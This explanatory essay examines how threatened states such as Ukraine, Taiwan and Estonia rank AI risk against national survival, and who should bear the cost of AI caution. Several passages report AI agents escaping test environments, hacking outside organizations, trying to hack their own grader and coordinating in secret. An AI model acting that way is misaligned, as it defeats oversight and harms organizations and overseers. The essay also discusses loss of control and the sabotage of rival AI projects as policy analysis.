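# How countries under threat weigh AI risk against other dangers, and who should pay for AI caution

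## What is being weighed: national survival, human extinction and calls for AI caution

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have warned for years that their technology could escape human control and kill or disempower everyone. In 2026 several of them began asking governments to help slow its development. Some countries that a slowdown would affect are at war or expect an attack within years, and for them AI is also a means of defence. People who accept the same facts still disagree about how such a country should rank the danger from AI against the danger of attack, and who should pay if it holds back.

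On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, asked his industry to slow down because AI was improving faster than anyone's ability to control it. That same month, Russia was bombing Ukrainian civilian infrastructure with its newest attack drones, which fly faster than earlier ones and share information and orders through a mesh network. The Economist contrasted the two events in a leader, whose Spanish version is Ámbito's *¿Se puede detener la carrera armamentista de la inteligencia artificial?* Ukraine's inventiveness with drones had helped it beat back waves of Russian attacks and strike deep inside Russia, which The Economist took as proof that even a small technical lead counts in wartime. It concluded that the world must urgently try to prevent an AI catastrophe and that democracies must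 not fall behind authoritarian states, and it called these tasks difficult and contradictory.

Experts disagree about how much a small lead is worth. David Petraeus, a former head of the CIA, told the House of Lords in early September that defenders can bring down 90 per cent of drones but have no defence against AI-directed swarms, as Hauschild reported in *Race to build drone swarms could decide Ukraine, says Petraeus* (2026). He thinks whoever gets swarms first makes a leap forward. Vitaliy Goncharuk, who used to chair Ukraine's Artificial Intelligence Committee, told The Strategist, an Australian security journal, that the ability to produce more, rather than innovation, decides the contest. Both may be right, because a new idea helps until the enemy copies it and builds it in bulk. Russia has become good at that, so Ukraine needs the next idea soon after the last one. Neither man was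 talking about the giant general-purpose models that Amodei wants to slow, and much of the argument depends on how far those models can be kept separate from the AI used in drones.

### Three kinds of danger

An **existential risk** is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The main example here is **loss of control**, in which AI systems act against their operators' wishes and nobody can reliably stop or correct them. If the systems were far more capable than people, this could harm everyone alive and everyone who might have lived later. Nobody knows when it would happen, and experts disagree on whether it will. *Converging Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) sorts opinion into three outlooks. In the "mirage" outlook, AI is overhyped. In the "normal technology" outlook, it is powerful but manageable. Loss of control, with possibly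 existential results, is a main risk only in the "autonomous power" outlook.

A **civilizational threat** is a danger to humanity or world civilization as a whole, rather than to a single country. Every existential risk is a civilizational threat, but humanity could survive some civilizational threats. The usual example is a general nuclear war. The Ukrainian weekly ZN.UA points out that most of its victims would die from broken supply chains rather than from blast and radiation, so people would also die in countries that no missile had hit. Such a war could begin with minutes of warning, but none has happened in the eight decades since the first atomic bombs.

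A **national existential threat** is a danger that one state or people will be destroyed, conquered or permanently lose self-rule. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, now in its fifth year, is one. It mostly harms the people of two countries, and it is already happening, so nobody needs a forecast to believe in it. The political scientist Jan Zielonka made this point in Rzeczpospolita's *AI nas nie zabije. Zrobią to ludzie, na których głosujecie*. He says the war has killed more than half a million soldiers on both sides, calls that number a fact and not futurology, and for now fears people more than AI. The war is an existential threat to the nation because it could end Ukraine as a self-governing state, an outcome that, unlike the deaths, is uncertain.

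A **threatened state** is a country that is under armed attack or faces a credible threat of attack on its territory or existence within years. Ukraine is under attack, and Taiwan and several of Russia's neighbours have reason to think they face such a threat.

Security planners often calculate risk as threat times vulnerability times consequence, a formula the Federation of American Scientists also uses. Threat covers the actors and their capabilities and intentions, vulnerability covers the weak points they could exploit, and consequence is the resulting harm. Ukraine knows the threat and its own vulnerability from experience. For extinction by AI, the consequence is the largest possible, but informed people differ enormously in their estimates of threat and vulnerability, so the calculated risk is also uncertain. Two people using the same formula can rank the dangers in opposite orders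 if one ranks them by how much would be lost and the other by how well each danger is established.

### Frontier AI and military AI

**Frontier AI** means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models write most of the code at the major AI companies, according to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. Frontier models also work in teams as agents, programs that pursue a task over many steps on their own. Some of those agents have broken out of their test environments and hacked outside organizations.

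**Military AI** is AI used for defence tasks such as targeting, interception, intelligence and logistics, whether or not it runs on frontier models, and much of it does not. For example, software that keeps a drone on its target after the radio link fails can run on a small onboard chip. *The autonomous arms race in the Russia–Ukraine war* (The Strategist, 2026) describes a Ukrainian arsenal that includes AI-enabled mid-range drones that hunt supply vehicles behind the front, along with long-range drones and naval drones that help blockade Russia at sea. An **autonomous weapon** is a narrower category, covering weapons that select and attack targets without further human action after a person activates them.

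Frontier AI and military AI overlap, so slowing the first could also affect armies. Anthropic has found users it suspects of being Houthi rebels in Yemen writing ballistic missile software with its models, according to the editorial in Ámbito, which also warns that a lead in AI would give China the upper hand in hacking and espionage. Smaller countries have a further reason to watch frontier AI. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) argues that AI, other things being equal, strongly favours major powers over smaller rivals, but also helps flexible innovators and hurts obsolete militaries. Ukraine has relied on flexible innovation, but it is unknown whether this would still work against an enemy with much better general-purpose models.

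### Kinds of AI caution

**AI caution** covers any safety limit on building, releasing or using AI, from testing rules to a full halt. These measures vary considerably, as do the countries they would affect.

- Testing and licensing rules let a model out only after someone has examined it. In June 2026 Amodei proposed mandatory independent tests and a government power to hold back dangerous releases. The work falls on the developers, most of them American or Chinese, and countries that import their models wait somewhat longer for them.
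- **Pacing** slows frontier development so that safety work and oversight can keep up. Training continues. The leading countries risk part of their lead, and all other countries get the next model's benefits later, including any military ones.
- A halt stops the training of more capable models altogether. Campaigners asked for a pause as early as 2023. A halt would cost most to a country whose enemy ignored it.
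- Limits on access or export decide who may have a model or the chips to build one. In May 2026 Anthropic opened its Mythos model to just 40 American government bodies and companies, as Kommersant's *Трамп отверг замедление развития ИИ из-за угрозы уничтожения человечества* recounts. Here the cost falls on outsiders by design, and an ally under attack can be an outsider.
- Rules on weapons restrict what armies may field, above all autonomous weapons. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, has himself asked for global rules of this kind, as OPB reported in *Ukraine’s Zelenskyy issues a stark warning about a global arms race* (2025). They would bear hardest on an army that sends machines forward to spare its soldiers.

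A government can favour one of these and oppose another without contradiction. Ukraine might welcome tests on frontier models but refuse any limit on its interceptors. **Burden-sharing** is how countries divide the costs of a measure that protects them all. It becomes an issue because those costs fall so unevenly, and it matters most to threatened states and to **middle powers**, meaning states other than the United States and China with some economic, military or supply-chain influence over AI.

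### The calls for pacing in 2026

The public campaign began with the companies' own staff. In August, employees of several AI companies signed an open letter asking for frontier AI development to be paced. Fin Moorhouse of Google DeepMind said in a comment printed by Deseret News (2026) that the scientists who tested the first nuclear reactor in 1942 built control rods to regulate its speed. In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and, in a post viewed more than 170 million times, accused the companies of gambling with everyone's lives.

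Amodei's essay followed on 12 September and gave two reasons for caution. The first was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI, which Amodei said had drastically sped up progress since the summer. The second was an attack by a swarm of OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and on other targets unrelated to their task. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group, and the swarm tried to hack the program that was grading it. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be a global disaster but far short of extinction, so the nearest danger in the essay is civilizational, and the existential danger would come later if the same trend continued.

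The plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei estimated that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. To keep China from catching up, the plan also included limits on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to the country, The Indian Express reports in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

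Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed within an hour, and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, wrote "Dario is right", according to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026). Altman also promised to bring in outside evaluators. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk then added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. This is a large qualification, because holding back releases does nothing about AI that speeds up AI research inside a company, which was the first of Amodei's two concerns.

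President Donald Trump rejected the idea the next day. He told reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there "because whoever wins AI wins", and that the critics were raising "things that won't happen", AP reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. On 14 September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Vice President JD Vance said that companies begging for regulation felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to The New Republic's *Trump and JD Vance Completely Shut Down Calls for AI Guardrails*. David Sacks, who designed the administration's light-touch policy, told the companies to slow down if they wished and to stop pretending that they needed permission, according to Reporter.gr's *Κόντρα στο ρεύμα ο Τραμπ*. Sacks's argument is weak on the question of permission, because Amodei and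 others had asked for relief from antitrust law so that rivals could coordinate.

The American refusal rests on rivalry with China. The United States does not expect to be conquered, so it is not a threatened state in the sense used above, but its government still would not accept the risk of falling behind. China also reacted negatively. The state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI and preserve American hegemony, in a passage Alberto quotes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations judged that the companies' alarm had real causes but that their competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

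Washington did take some small steps. On 29 September Trump and six technology executives, among them Amodei and Musk, signed a White House accord on what the president now wanted officials to call "super intelligence". The companies agreed to monitor their models, check those controls internally, hire outside auditors and have a board committee oversee the work, according to IANS in *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, as Hindustan Times notes in *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. It is a voluntary form of testing, in the terms used above, and none of its four layers limits the speed of development. The White House also took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. In November, after his party lost the midterm elections, Trump declared himself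 "100% in favor of Super Intelligence" in a post that The Daily Beast quotes in *Routed Trump Delivers Bizarre Lecture to ‘Foolish’ Leaders*.

Anthropic also acted on its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei reported that by November it had begun working with embedded evaluators, the first step of the September plan. He also asked for a law with speed limits against full recursive self-improvement. He repeated that stopping or pausing AI altogether was infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not reach powerful AI first.

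### Four views of the ranking

There are broadly four views on how threatened states should weigh AI caution. Some people put national survival first and think a country fighting for its existence has little obligation to guard against a danger that may never arrive. Others think a danger to everyone outranks a danger to one country, because that country's people would die too. A third group thinks there is no single ranking, because what counts as existential depends on how exposed a country is. A fourth group would compromise by slowing frontier AI but exempting defence. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a related policy called **defensive acceleration**, which would speed up technologies that favour defence over attack.

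People disagree first on a question of principle, whether a threat must endanger all of humanity to take priority. They also disagree on matters closer to questions of fact: how governments rank AI risk when they have to choose, what a country under attack would lose from an AI slowdown, and whether countries in that position have kept to limits on weapons before. Even people who agreed on all of this could disagree about who should bear the burden of caution.

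## The view that national survival comes first

People who put national survival first think that a government whose country may be conquered should not weaken its defence to reduce the risk of AI escaping human control. They may still accept that this could happen one day. Ukrainian officials usually make this argument in a sentence or two. The full argument is as follows.

1. The attack is happening now, and if the defence fails, the country could cease to exist as a self-governing state.
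2. An outnumbered army needs AI to hold its ground.
3. The enemy is putting AI into its own weapons and will not stop because the defender does.
4. A defender that holds back alone therefore becomes more likely to lose, and humanity as a whole becomes hardly any safer.
5. A state that has fallen has no say in humanity's future, including in how humanity governs AI.
6. A government's first duty is to protect its own people from a danger that has already reached them.

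People who hold this view conclude that, while the threat lasts, a threatened state should refuse any limit on AI that weakens its defence, even one meant to prevent human extinction.

The duty to one's own people is a moral claim, and anyone who ranks dangers by the number of lives at stake will dispute it. Most of the view's other claims are factual, and much of the evidence on them comes from Ukraine.

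Ukraine is undoubtedly under attack, but its defeat is much less certain. On 23 September 2026 President Zelensky told the UN General Assembly that Russia had fired 63,000 attack drones and more than 2,100 missiles at Ukraine in eight months, according to the President of Ukraine's official transcript. More than 7,700 of the drones were jet-powered, and Zelensky said these now came every hour. He also said that Russia had taken little more than 1,000 square kilometres in those months, that Ukraine had already won back a good part of it, and that almost 249,000 Russian soldiers had been killed or badly wounded in the advance. The President's official summary adds the claim that Ukraine has proved a country can survive against a much larger enemy. A wartime president has strong reasons to make such claims, but if the figures are even roughly right, Ukraine was not close to being conquered in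 2026. The fall of the state is therefore a possibility, like an AI catastrophe, although the evidence that the state could fall is far better. Defenders of the view can fairly answer that Ukraine is holding out because of its weapons, so its success is no reason to give any of them up.

A fallen state has no say, almost by definition, but how much that matters depends on how much say it had before. Ukraine builds no frontier models, so losing its say would change little in how the world governs them. The claim matters more if one conquest leads to others. Zelensky warned in the same speech that Russia covets Moldova and keeps threatening Poland and the Baltic states. If democracies fell one after another, the conquerors would have more say over what happens with AI.

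### What AI does for an outnumbered army

Danylo Tsvok leads the Defense Artificial Intelligence Center, which Ukraine's Defence Ministry set up in March 2026. He previously held the government's top civilian post on AI. He told AP in April that Ukraine had to make decisions faster than its enemy and that AI was "not only a competitive advantage. It's about our survival." He also said that AI was already helping Ukraine hold territory and reducing the risks to its soldiers.

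Russia has more soldiers and more money, so Ukraine gains from anything that lets one soldier do the work of several or keeps soldiers away from the front. Ground robots carry supplies, bring out the wounded and sometimes fight. AP reports that Zelensky counted more than 20,000 missions by these robots in three months of 2026, including one successful attack in which no soldiers took part. But a robot that a person steers remotely needs no AI, so the count is better evidence for machines in general than for AI. The case for AI is clearer where the enemy jams radio signals, because many of the newer systems can stay on a target even then. Developers are also testing software that coordinates groups of drones to reduce each operator's workload.

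AI also helps to protect cities. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* (2026) reports that cheap interceptor drones with AI assistance succeed up to 95 per cent of the time. These interceptors now account for nearly 30 per cent of the aerial targets Ukraine brings down. Each one saves an expensive air-defence missile, which matters because even rich countries cannot buy enough of them.

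Tsvok expects smart weapons to work together on the battlefield under a single system of assessment, and he thinks this could take three to five years. Part of the claim that AI is about survival is therefore a forecast, and some AI developers expect the dangers of their technology to become acute over the same period. Tsvok also runs an agency whose purpose is to spread military AI, with money from the British Ministry of Defence, so he would be unlikely to play down its value, although Russia's behaviour supports his view.

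In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three people near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian investigators cited in iDNES.cz's *Příští rok již možná povede válku AI* (2026) said the drone had no antenna for communicating with an operator. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Zelensky, fears that Russia will soon put similar technology into its long-range Shahed drones. Ukraine defends itself partly by jamming the link between drone and operator, which doesn't work on a drone that has no such link. Each side's success at jamming gives the other a reason to build weapons that work without an operator, and neither can easily be the first to stop building them.

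Ukraine has already seen the harm that falling slightly behind in technology can do. Ivan Stupak, a former officer of Ukraine's security service, said in OBOZ.UA's *Закончить войну до того, как ИИ выйдет из-под контроля* (2026) that Ukraine shoots down 90 to 95 per cent of ordinary Shaheds but only about 60 per cent of the jet-powered ones. On those figures, a jet-powered Shahed is at least four times as likely to get through as an ordinary one. Stupak described Ukraine as the side that is catching up. The improvement was in the engine, not in AI, but a Russian lead in software could have the same effect.

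All this is good evidence that Ukraine would suffer if it held back alone, but much weaker evidence that it would suffer under a limit that also bound Russia. A government that accepted the whole argument could still agree to such a limit if it had some way to check that Russia was complying.

### The rule that a human verifies the target

Ukraine has accepted one limit on its military AI. UNITED24 Media reports that the Defence Ministry's current rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a human to verify targets in the final stages of interception. Tsvok told AP that Ukraine was not trying to reach "100% autonomy" and wanted to be efficient on the battlefield. According to Stupak, the software may lock on to a target, but the operator gives the order to fire.

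It is hard to tell how firm the limit is. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone engineer, told New Scientist that about two years earlier Ukraine had sent out drones with no link to an operator and that they had killed Russian soldiers near Bakhmut. His statements are the only evidence that soldiers have died in this way, according to UNITED24 Media, an English-language outlet that grew out of the Ukrainian government's fundraising platform. The ministry's rule also has little other policy behind it, since Ukraine has no official policy or framework on deploying autonomous weapons, and a ministry can relax its own rule more easily than a parliament can repeal a law.

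Andrew Hoskins, a professor of AI, memory and war at the University of Edinburgh, thinks the rule of keeping a human in the loop protects nobody. He told UNITED24 Media that it was "a nonsensical argument", because operators are under constant pressure to defer to a system that is faster than they are and seems to have more authority. He thinks an operator who overrules the machine and turns out to be right changes nothing, and the next operator will be under the same pressure. This is a serious objection to relying on the rule as the main safeguard, but the rule may still be useful, because an operator who usually defers may stop an obvious mistake, such as a strike on an ambulance.

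The article's headline asks whether Ukraine should have to justify its use of battlefield AI. Some people regard the whole debate as a luxury for countries at peace. Despite his doubts about human control, Hoskins said that a country facing an existential threat will use "whatever means possible" and that international law will always clash with this to some extent. That prediction is plausible, but it does not settle what a country is entitled to do. States have also committed atrocities when they felt threatened, and nobody thinks the threat excused them. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, saw a need for clarity and called for a structural overhaul. Governments now use even the word "autonomous" ambiguously.

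The ministry's rule also poses a problem for the argument from survival. If fast decisions are as vital as Tsvok says, waiting for a human puts Ukraine at a disadvantage, which the ministry has accepted. It may have done so partly because a human check can prevent strikes on Ukraine's own troops and may reassure the Western partners with whom Tsvok wants closer integration. Both effects would help Ukraine survive. A threatened state can therefore put survival first and still restrain its weapons, as long as it judges that the restraint will not lose it the war.

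### What Zelensky asked the United Nations to slow down

Zelensky has given the best-known statement of the survival view and has also asked for restraint, sometimes in the same speech. "Weapons decide who survives," he told the General Assembly in September 2025 (President of Ukraine, *Speech by the President During the General Debate*, 2025). He said that international law does not work fully without powerful friends who will stand up for it, and that even they need weapons. He also said that Ukrainian farmers were learning to protect their machinery from drones, a far greater challenge for them than climate change. The farmers face their government's choice on a smaller scale, between a danger to everyone and an immediate danger to themselves.

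But Zelensky also called the current arms race the most destructive in history because it included AI. He said global rules on AI in weapons were as urgent as preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. He expected that drones would soon attack infrastructure and people with no human involved "except the few who control AI systems". His remedy was to stop Russia. He argued that this would be cheaper than building underground kindergartens or protecting every port from terrorists armed with sea drones, and that it would give the world a real chance to keep the arms race from ending in catastrophe for everyone. Zelensky therefore saw saving Ukraine and protecting humanity from AI weapons as largely the same task. This argument suits Ukraine's interests and is only partly convincing. Ending the war would remove Russia's and Ukraine's strongest reason to develop AI weapons quickly, but the United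 States and China would still have their own reasons to build them.

A year later, he recalled his line about weapons and survival and said that Ukraine had acted on it, according to the President of Ukraine's official transcript of the 2026 speech. His estimate of when AI would matter had changed. In 2025 he had said that simple drones were creating dead zones dozens of kilometres wide "without AI – yet". In March 2026 he told the British Parliament that drones and AI already largely determined what happened on the battlefield, as Glavcom's *Зеленський заявив, що війну треба завершити до втручання штучного інтелекту* (2026) reports. In September 2026 he warned that AI, and not only people, might begin to make battlefield decisions as early as 2027.

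Some newspapers took this as support for the AI companies' campaign. Vanguardia's *La guerra en Ucrania debe terminar* (2026), a Mexican report on the speech, said that Zelensky had joined dozens of world leaders and technology giants in asking for AI development to slow down. It then quoted him as saying that "the process" had to slow before the next stage. On its own, the quotation could well be about AI.

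The sentences before it rule this out. In ZN.UA's account, Zelensky had just said that the world could slow the development of lethal weapons, which had continued throughout the war and become a global threat. The English version in Kyiv Independent's *'Ukrainians did not choose this war. We choose not to die'* (2026) has the same order. Zelensky listed slowing the development of lethal weapons among Ukraine's aims, then said, "We need to slow it down before we reach the next stage." "It" refers to the development of weapons. He later repeated on Telegram that an end to the war would slow the development of lethal weapons, according to Standart's *Зеленски обяви изненадваща причина, която ще сложи край на войната* (2026).

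Zelensky asked the world to slow down weapons, and he named peace as the way to do it, so the reports that he joined the call to slow AI are wrong. He came close to the subject of frontier AI once, when he said that champions of AI admit it is mostly digital today but expect it to move one day into shaping matter. He concluded that "when that happens", it would be better to be at peace. He wanted the wars to be over before AI reached that point, whereas a supporter of pacing would have concluded that AI should reach it later. In the quoted passages, he neither endorses nor rejects a slower pace for the AI companies.

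His request is compatible with the survival argument, because a peace would restrain both armies and the argument is only against restraint that weakens the defender. His weapons exports are harder to reconcile with the request. In the 2025 speech he announced that Ukraine would open up arms exports and advertised the weapons as tested in a real war. In 2026 he promoted "Drone Deal", a programme for working with other countries to defend against drones, under the motto of peace through defence. This is close to defensive acceleration, and much of what Ukraine offers does protect people. But Ukraine also makes long-range attack drones, and by selling battle-tested weapons it helps spread the technology it wants the world to slow.

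### Whose problem is loss of control?

A different reply from Ukraine is that loss of control is a problem for other countries. When OBOZ.UA asked Stupak about Zelensky's warning, he said it did not concern Ukraine because the country has no advanced AI of the kind OpenAI builds. Only the United States and China have such systems, he said, and Russia certainly does not. Ukraine receives limited versions from companies such as the American data-analysis firm Palantir, mostly to find patterns in large amounts of data. Stupak therefore saw AI as purely helpful to Ukraine for now, though he still thought the president's appeal was apt.

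Stupak is right about who can act, because Ukraine cannot set the pace of a technology it does not develop. Removing the software from its drones would not make the models in American and Chinese data centres any safer. This is the best support for the claim that a defender's restraint would do little for humanity. It also makes the conflict between survival and AI caution smaller than it seems, because the measures that most directly address loss of control apply to companies in other countries. They would affect Ukraine mainly through its access to frontier models, which OpenAI had just begun to provide for cyber defence.

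Stupak is wrong, however, if he means that only the countries that build frontier AI would be harmed, and his own examples are evidence against that. He mentioned an OpenAI agent's attack on an Australian government website. According to the interview's editors, the agent broke into a portal for medical statistics in June 2026, and OpenAI's agents had secretly used a German programming site to coordinate their work. Neither the Australian agency nor the German site had built the agents. Asked how bad things could get, Stupak imagined an AI that obtained the launch codes for nuclear weapons or made nuclear power stations explode like the one at Chernobyl, in Ukraine. A country that had no part in causing such a disaster could still be harmed by it, and one whose power grid is already under bombardment would probably cope worse than most.

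### The warning about a testing ground

The argument from survival treats AI as a tool Ukraine uses for its own ends, but others worry that outsiders are using Ukraine. On 2 July 2026 the embassy of the Order of Malta, a Catholic order that does humanitarian work, held a conference in Kyiv on AI in Ukraine's humanitarian crisis. Makarevych (2026) reports in *Ukraine Shouldn't Be AI Testing Ground, Order of Malta Warns* that experts there welcomed AI for clearing mines, assessing damage, health care and countering disinformation, but warned that Ukraine must not become a playground for unethical experiments.

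Ukraine's government partly encourages the country's use as a testing ground. AP reports that it is opening its extensive battlefield data to Western and Gulf partners while seeking money, larger production and a place in security alliances. This is a sensible trade for a country with little money and much experience of modern war. But a government that needs help to survive cannot easily refuse its helpers' conditions, and the soldiers and civilians recorded in the data had little say in the trade. They would also be the first to suffer if a system failed.

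The warning shows a weakness in the conclusion that a threatened state should refuse every limit that weakens its defence. Almost any safeguard slows something down, so an official or a supplier could describe it as a threat to survival. They could say this even of rules on testing medical software on traumatized civilians, which would not weaken the front line. Somebody has to decide which safeguards really threaten survival, and the people best placed to judge often have an interest in the answer.

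### Israel, Taiwan, South Korea and Estonia

Other threatened states also want AI for their armies, but they describe its purpose differently. In Israel, the case most similar to Ukraine, the Defence Ministry created an AI and Autonomy Administration in January 2025 to develop AI and autonomous systems for all branches of the armed forces. Eyal Zamir, then the ministry's director general, expected soldiers and autonomous machines to fight side by side. Israel presents this as a way to keep a technological lead over its enemies, whereas Ukraine wants AI to make up for having fewer people and less money than Russia.

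Taiwan's government links AI to prosperity at least as much as to national survival. President Lai Ching-te wants to turn the country into an "AI island" and has promoted ten AI infrastructure projects. The legislature passed a basic law on AI in December 2025. The special defence budget Lai proposed in November 2025 also included AI-assisted command systems. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, so a strong AI industry also gives other countries a reason to care about Taiwan's fate. Ukraine has no comparable control over the supply of frontier AI.

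South Korea has gone furthest in treating AI itself as a danger. On 24 September 2025, the day of Zelensky's first speech on AI weapons, President Lee Jae-myung chaired a UN Security Council debate on AI. Lee compared today's AI to a tiger cub that might grow up to devour people or become a friendly companion. He also wants South Korea to be one of the world's top three AI powers, and in November 2025 he asked parliament to triple spending on AI and to turn the armed forces into a smart, AI-based military. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, imposes safety duties on developers of the largest models but exempts AI that serves only national defence or security. South Korea borders a nuclear-armed enemy but has had an armistice since 1953, which leaves its government more room to plan for slower dangers.

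Estonia, which borders Russia, is making AI a large part of schooling. Its AI Leap programme began in September 2025 with about 20,000 upper-secondary pupils, and aims to teach them to use AI tools well. The government also takes the Russian threat seriously, and decided in 2025 to raise defence spending above 5 per cent of national income. But the benefits of teaching sixteen-year-olds come over decades. Estonia can still plan that far ahead, whereas Tsvok's plans for Ukraine cover three to five years.

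## The view that a danger to everyone outranks a danger to one country

Some people accept everything Ukraine says about the war and still rank the danger from AI higher. They have two reasons, which don't depend on each other. The argument from scale is that if humanity died out, all the generations that would have followed would never live. The shared-danger argument is that, even considering only people alive now, an AI beyond anyone's control would threaten Ukrainians as much as Americans.

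### The argument from scale

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the argument its best-known form at the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone, and asked whether the difference between the first two or the last two is greater. He expected most people to choose the first two, because nearly all the deaths occur in that step. He thought the difference between the last two was very much greater, because survivors of the smaller war could eventually rebuild. Civilization is only a few thousand years old and the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion, so killing everyone would prevent almost all of the history humanity could have.

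Parfit thought people could reach this conclusion for different reasons. A utilitarian would regret the lost happiness, and others would regret the science, art and moral progress that never happened. Both have to believe that it is bad if good lives or achievements never exist, even though nobody is left to miss them. Someone who rejects that belief will see the final step as little more than the last 1 per cent of the deaths.

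Nick Bostrom quantified this view in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). If a billion people can live on Earth at any one time for a billion years, and each lives for about a century, there is room for 10<sup>16</sup> more lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then save 100 million lives on average, more than twice the population of Ukraine before the invasion. Bostrom concluded that people who want to help humanity as a whole should above all try to raise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe.

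Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) counts a permanent collapse of civilization and a worldwide tyranny that nobody could overthrow as existential catastrophes, alongside extinction. Ord's rough personal estimate of the total existential risk over the next hundred years was one in six, including one in ten from AI with the wrong goals and about one in a thousand from nuclear war.

On this view, the conquest of Ukraine, or even a nuclear strike on Kyiv, is not in the same class as extinction, because humanity could recover from it even if Ukrainians could not. A threatened state could still appeal to Ord's wider definition. If a conqueror could use AI to make its rule worldwide and permanent, resisting it would also protect humanity's future. But the state would have to show that losing its particular war would make that outcome more likely. Taiwan could argue this more easily than Ukraine because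 it faces one of the two leading AI powers.

### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad used the same kind of arithmetic to reach a more modest conclusion in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). According to Riley Harris's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Thorstad began with a simple model by Ord and Tom Adamczewski. It assumes that every century of human life has the same value and carries the same risk of extinction.

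If the risk is 20 per cent per century, humanity can expect a future worth four centuries. Halving the risk for this century alone raises that to four and a half. If the risk is 2 per cent, the expected future is worth 49 centuries, and halving this century's risk raises it to 49 and a half. The gain is half a century in both cases. In general, if a century is worth *v* and the risk is *r*, the future is worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, and removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk adds *fv*, whatever *r* is. Removing all of it adds the value of one century. That is an enormous good but far less than Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup> lives, because later centuries remain as risky as before. People who believe that the risk is high and will stay high cannot also expect humanity to last a billion years.

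Thorstad then relaxed the assumptions. He let safety measures have lasting effects, raised the risk and made later centuries more valuable, and found that none of these changes alone made existential risk overwhelmingly important. That conclusion requires what he calls the time of perils hypothesis, in which a fairly short dangerous period is followed by extremely low risk for the rest of history. He examined three arguments for it. The first is that humanity's wisdom will catch up with its power, but nobody has stated this argument precisely. The second is that richer societies will spend more on safety, but in the economic model behind this argument, risk comes from consumption, whereas the worst risks probably come from new technology. The third is that people will settle other planets, but this would give little protection against misaligned AI.

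One commenter on Harris's summary replied that Thorstad had left out the main reason people believe in the hypothesis, which is that a superintelligence that worked as intended might keep humanity safe for good. Another commenter called this severely unproven. A different reply requires much less confidence in a safe future. Even a 1 per cent chance of a safe future lasting 10,000 centuries averages out to 100 centuries, far more than the four in the high-risk example. The multiplication is correct, but many people reasonably distrust it because a small chance of a vast future determines almost the whole result.

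The dispute matters less than it may seem for ranking AI against one country's war. Suppose a measure cut this century's extinction risk by a hundredth, for example from 10 to 9.9 per cent. In Thorstad's simple model, this is worth 1 per cent of a century of everyone's lives, and Ukrainians are less than half of 1 per cent of the world's people. If all lives count equally, that small reduction is worth more than the survival of everyone in Ukraine, even in the simple model. Thorstad's objection therefore counts against the claim that existential risk outweighs everything else put together, and it leaves room for other global priorities. To justify giving its own people extra weight, a government needs a different argument, based on the ethics of partiality.

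### The danger that threatened states share

A government that cares only about its own citizens still has a reason to fear loss of control, because its citizens would be among the victims. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue on national security grounds that a race for dominance through AI endangers every state. If the leading country loses control of its AI, everyone's survival is at risk, and if it keeps control, it can dominate its rivals.

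They also describe a gradual way of losing control that is close to Ukraine's situation. An army without AI would be outmatched, so a government trying to survive hands one decision after another to machines, each time for a sensible reason, until people no longer have effective control. Ukraine's rule that a human must verify targets is a small defence against this, and it would be the first safeguard Ukraine abandoned if the front began to collapse.

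But the three do not ask anyone to disarm, and they advise countries to adopt AI weapons. They expect a voluntary moratorium to fail because armies want the capabilities that would trigger it and nobody could verify that a rival had stopped. They rely on sabotage to restrain the most dangerous projects, under a system they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Any state that tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligence would have to expect its rivals to spy on the project, corrupt the training or, as a last resort, bomb the data centres.

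This system would give most threatened states little say. Estonia cannot credibly threaten an American or Chinese data centre, so the great powers would have to decide for it which risks were acceptable. Taiwan might even be worse off. Hendrycks and colleagues want countries such as the United States to make advanced chips at home so that they depend less on Taiwan, which would also give other countries less reason to defend the island.

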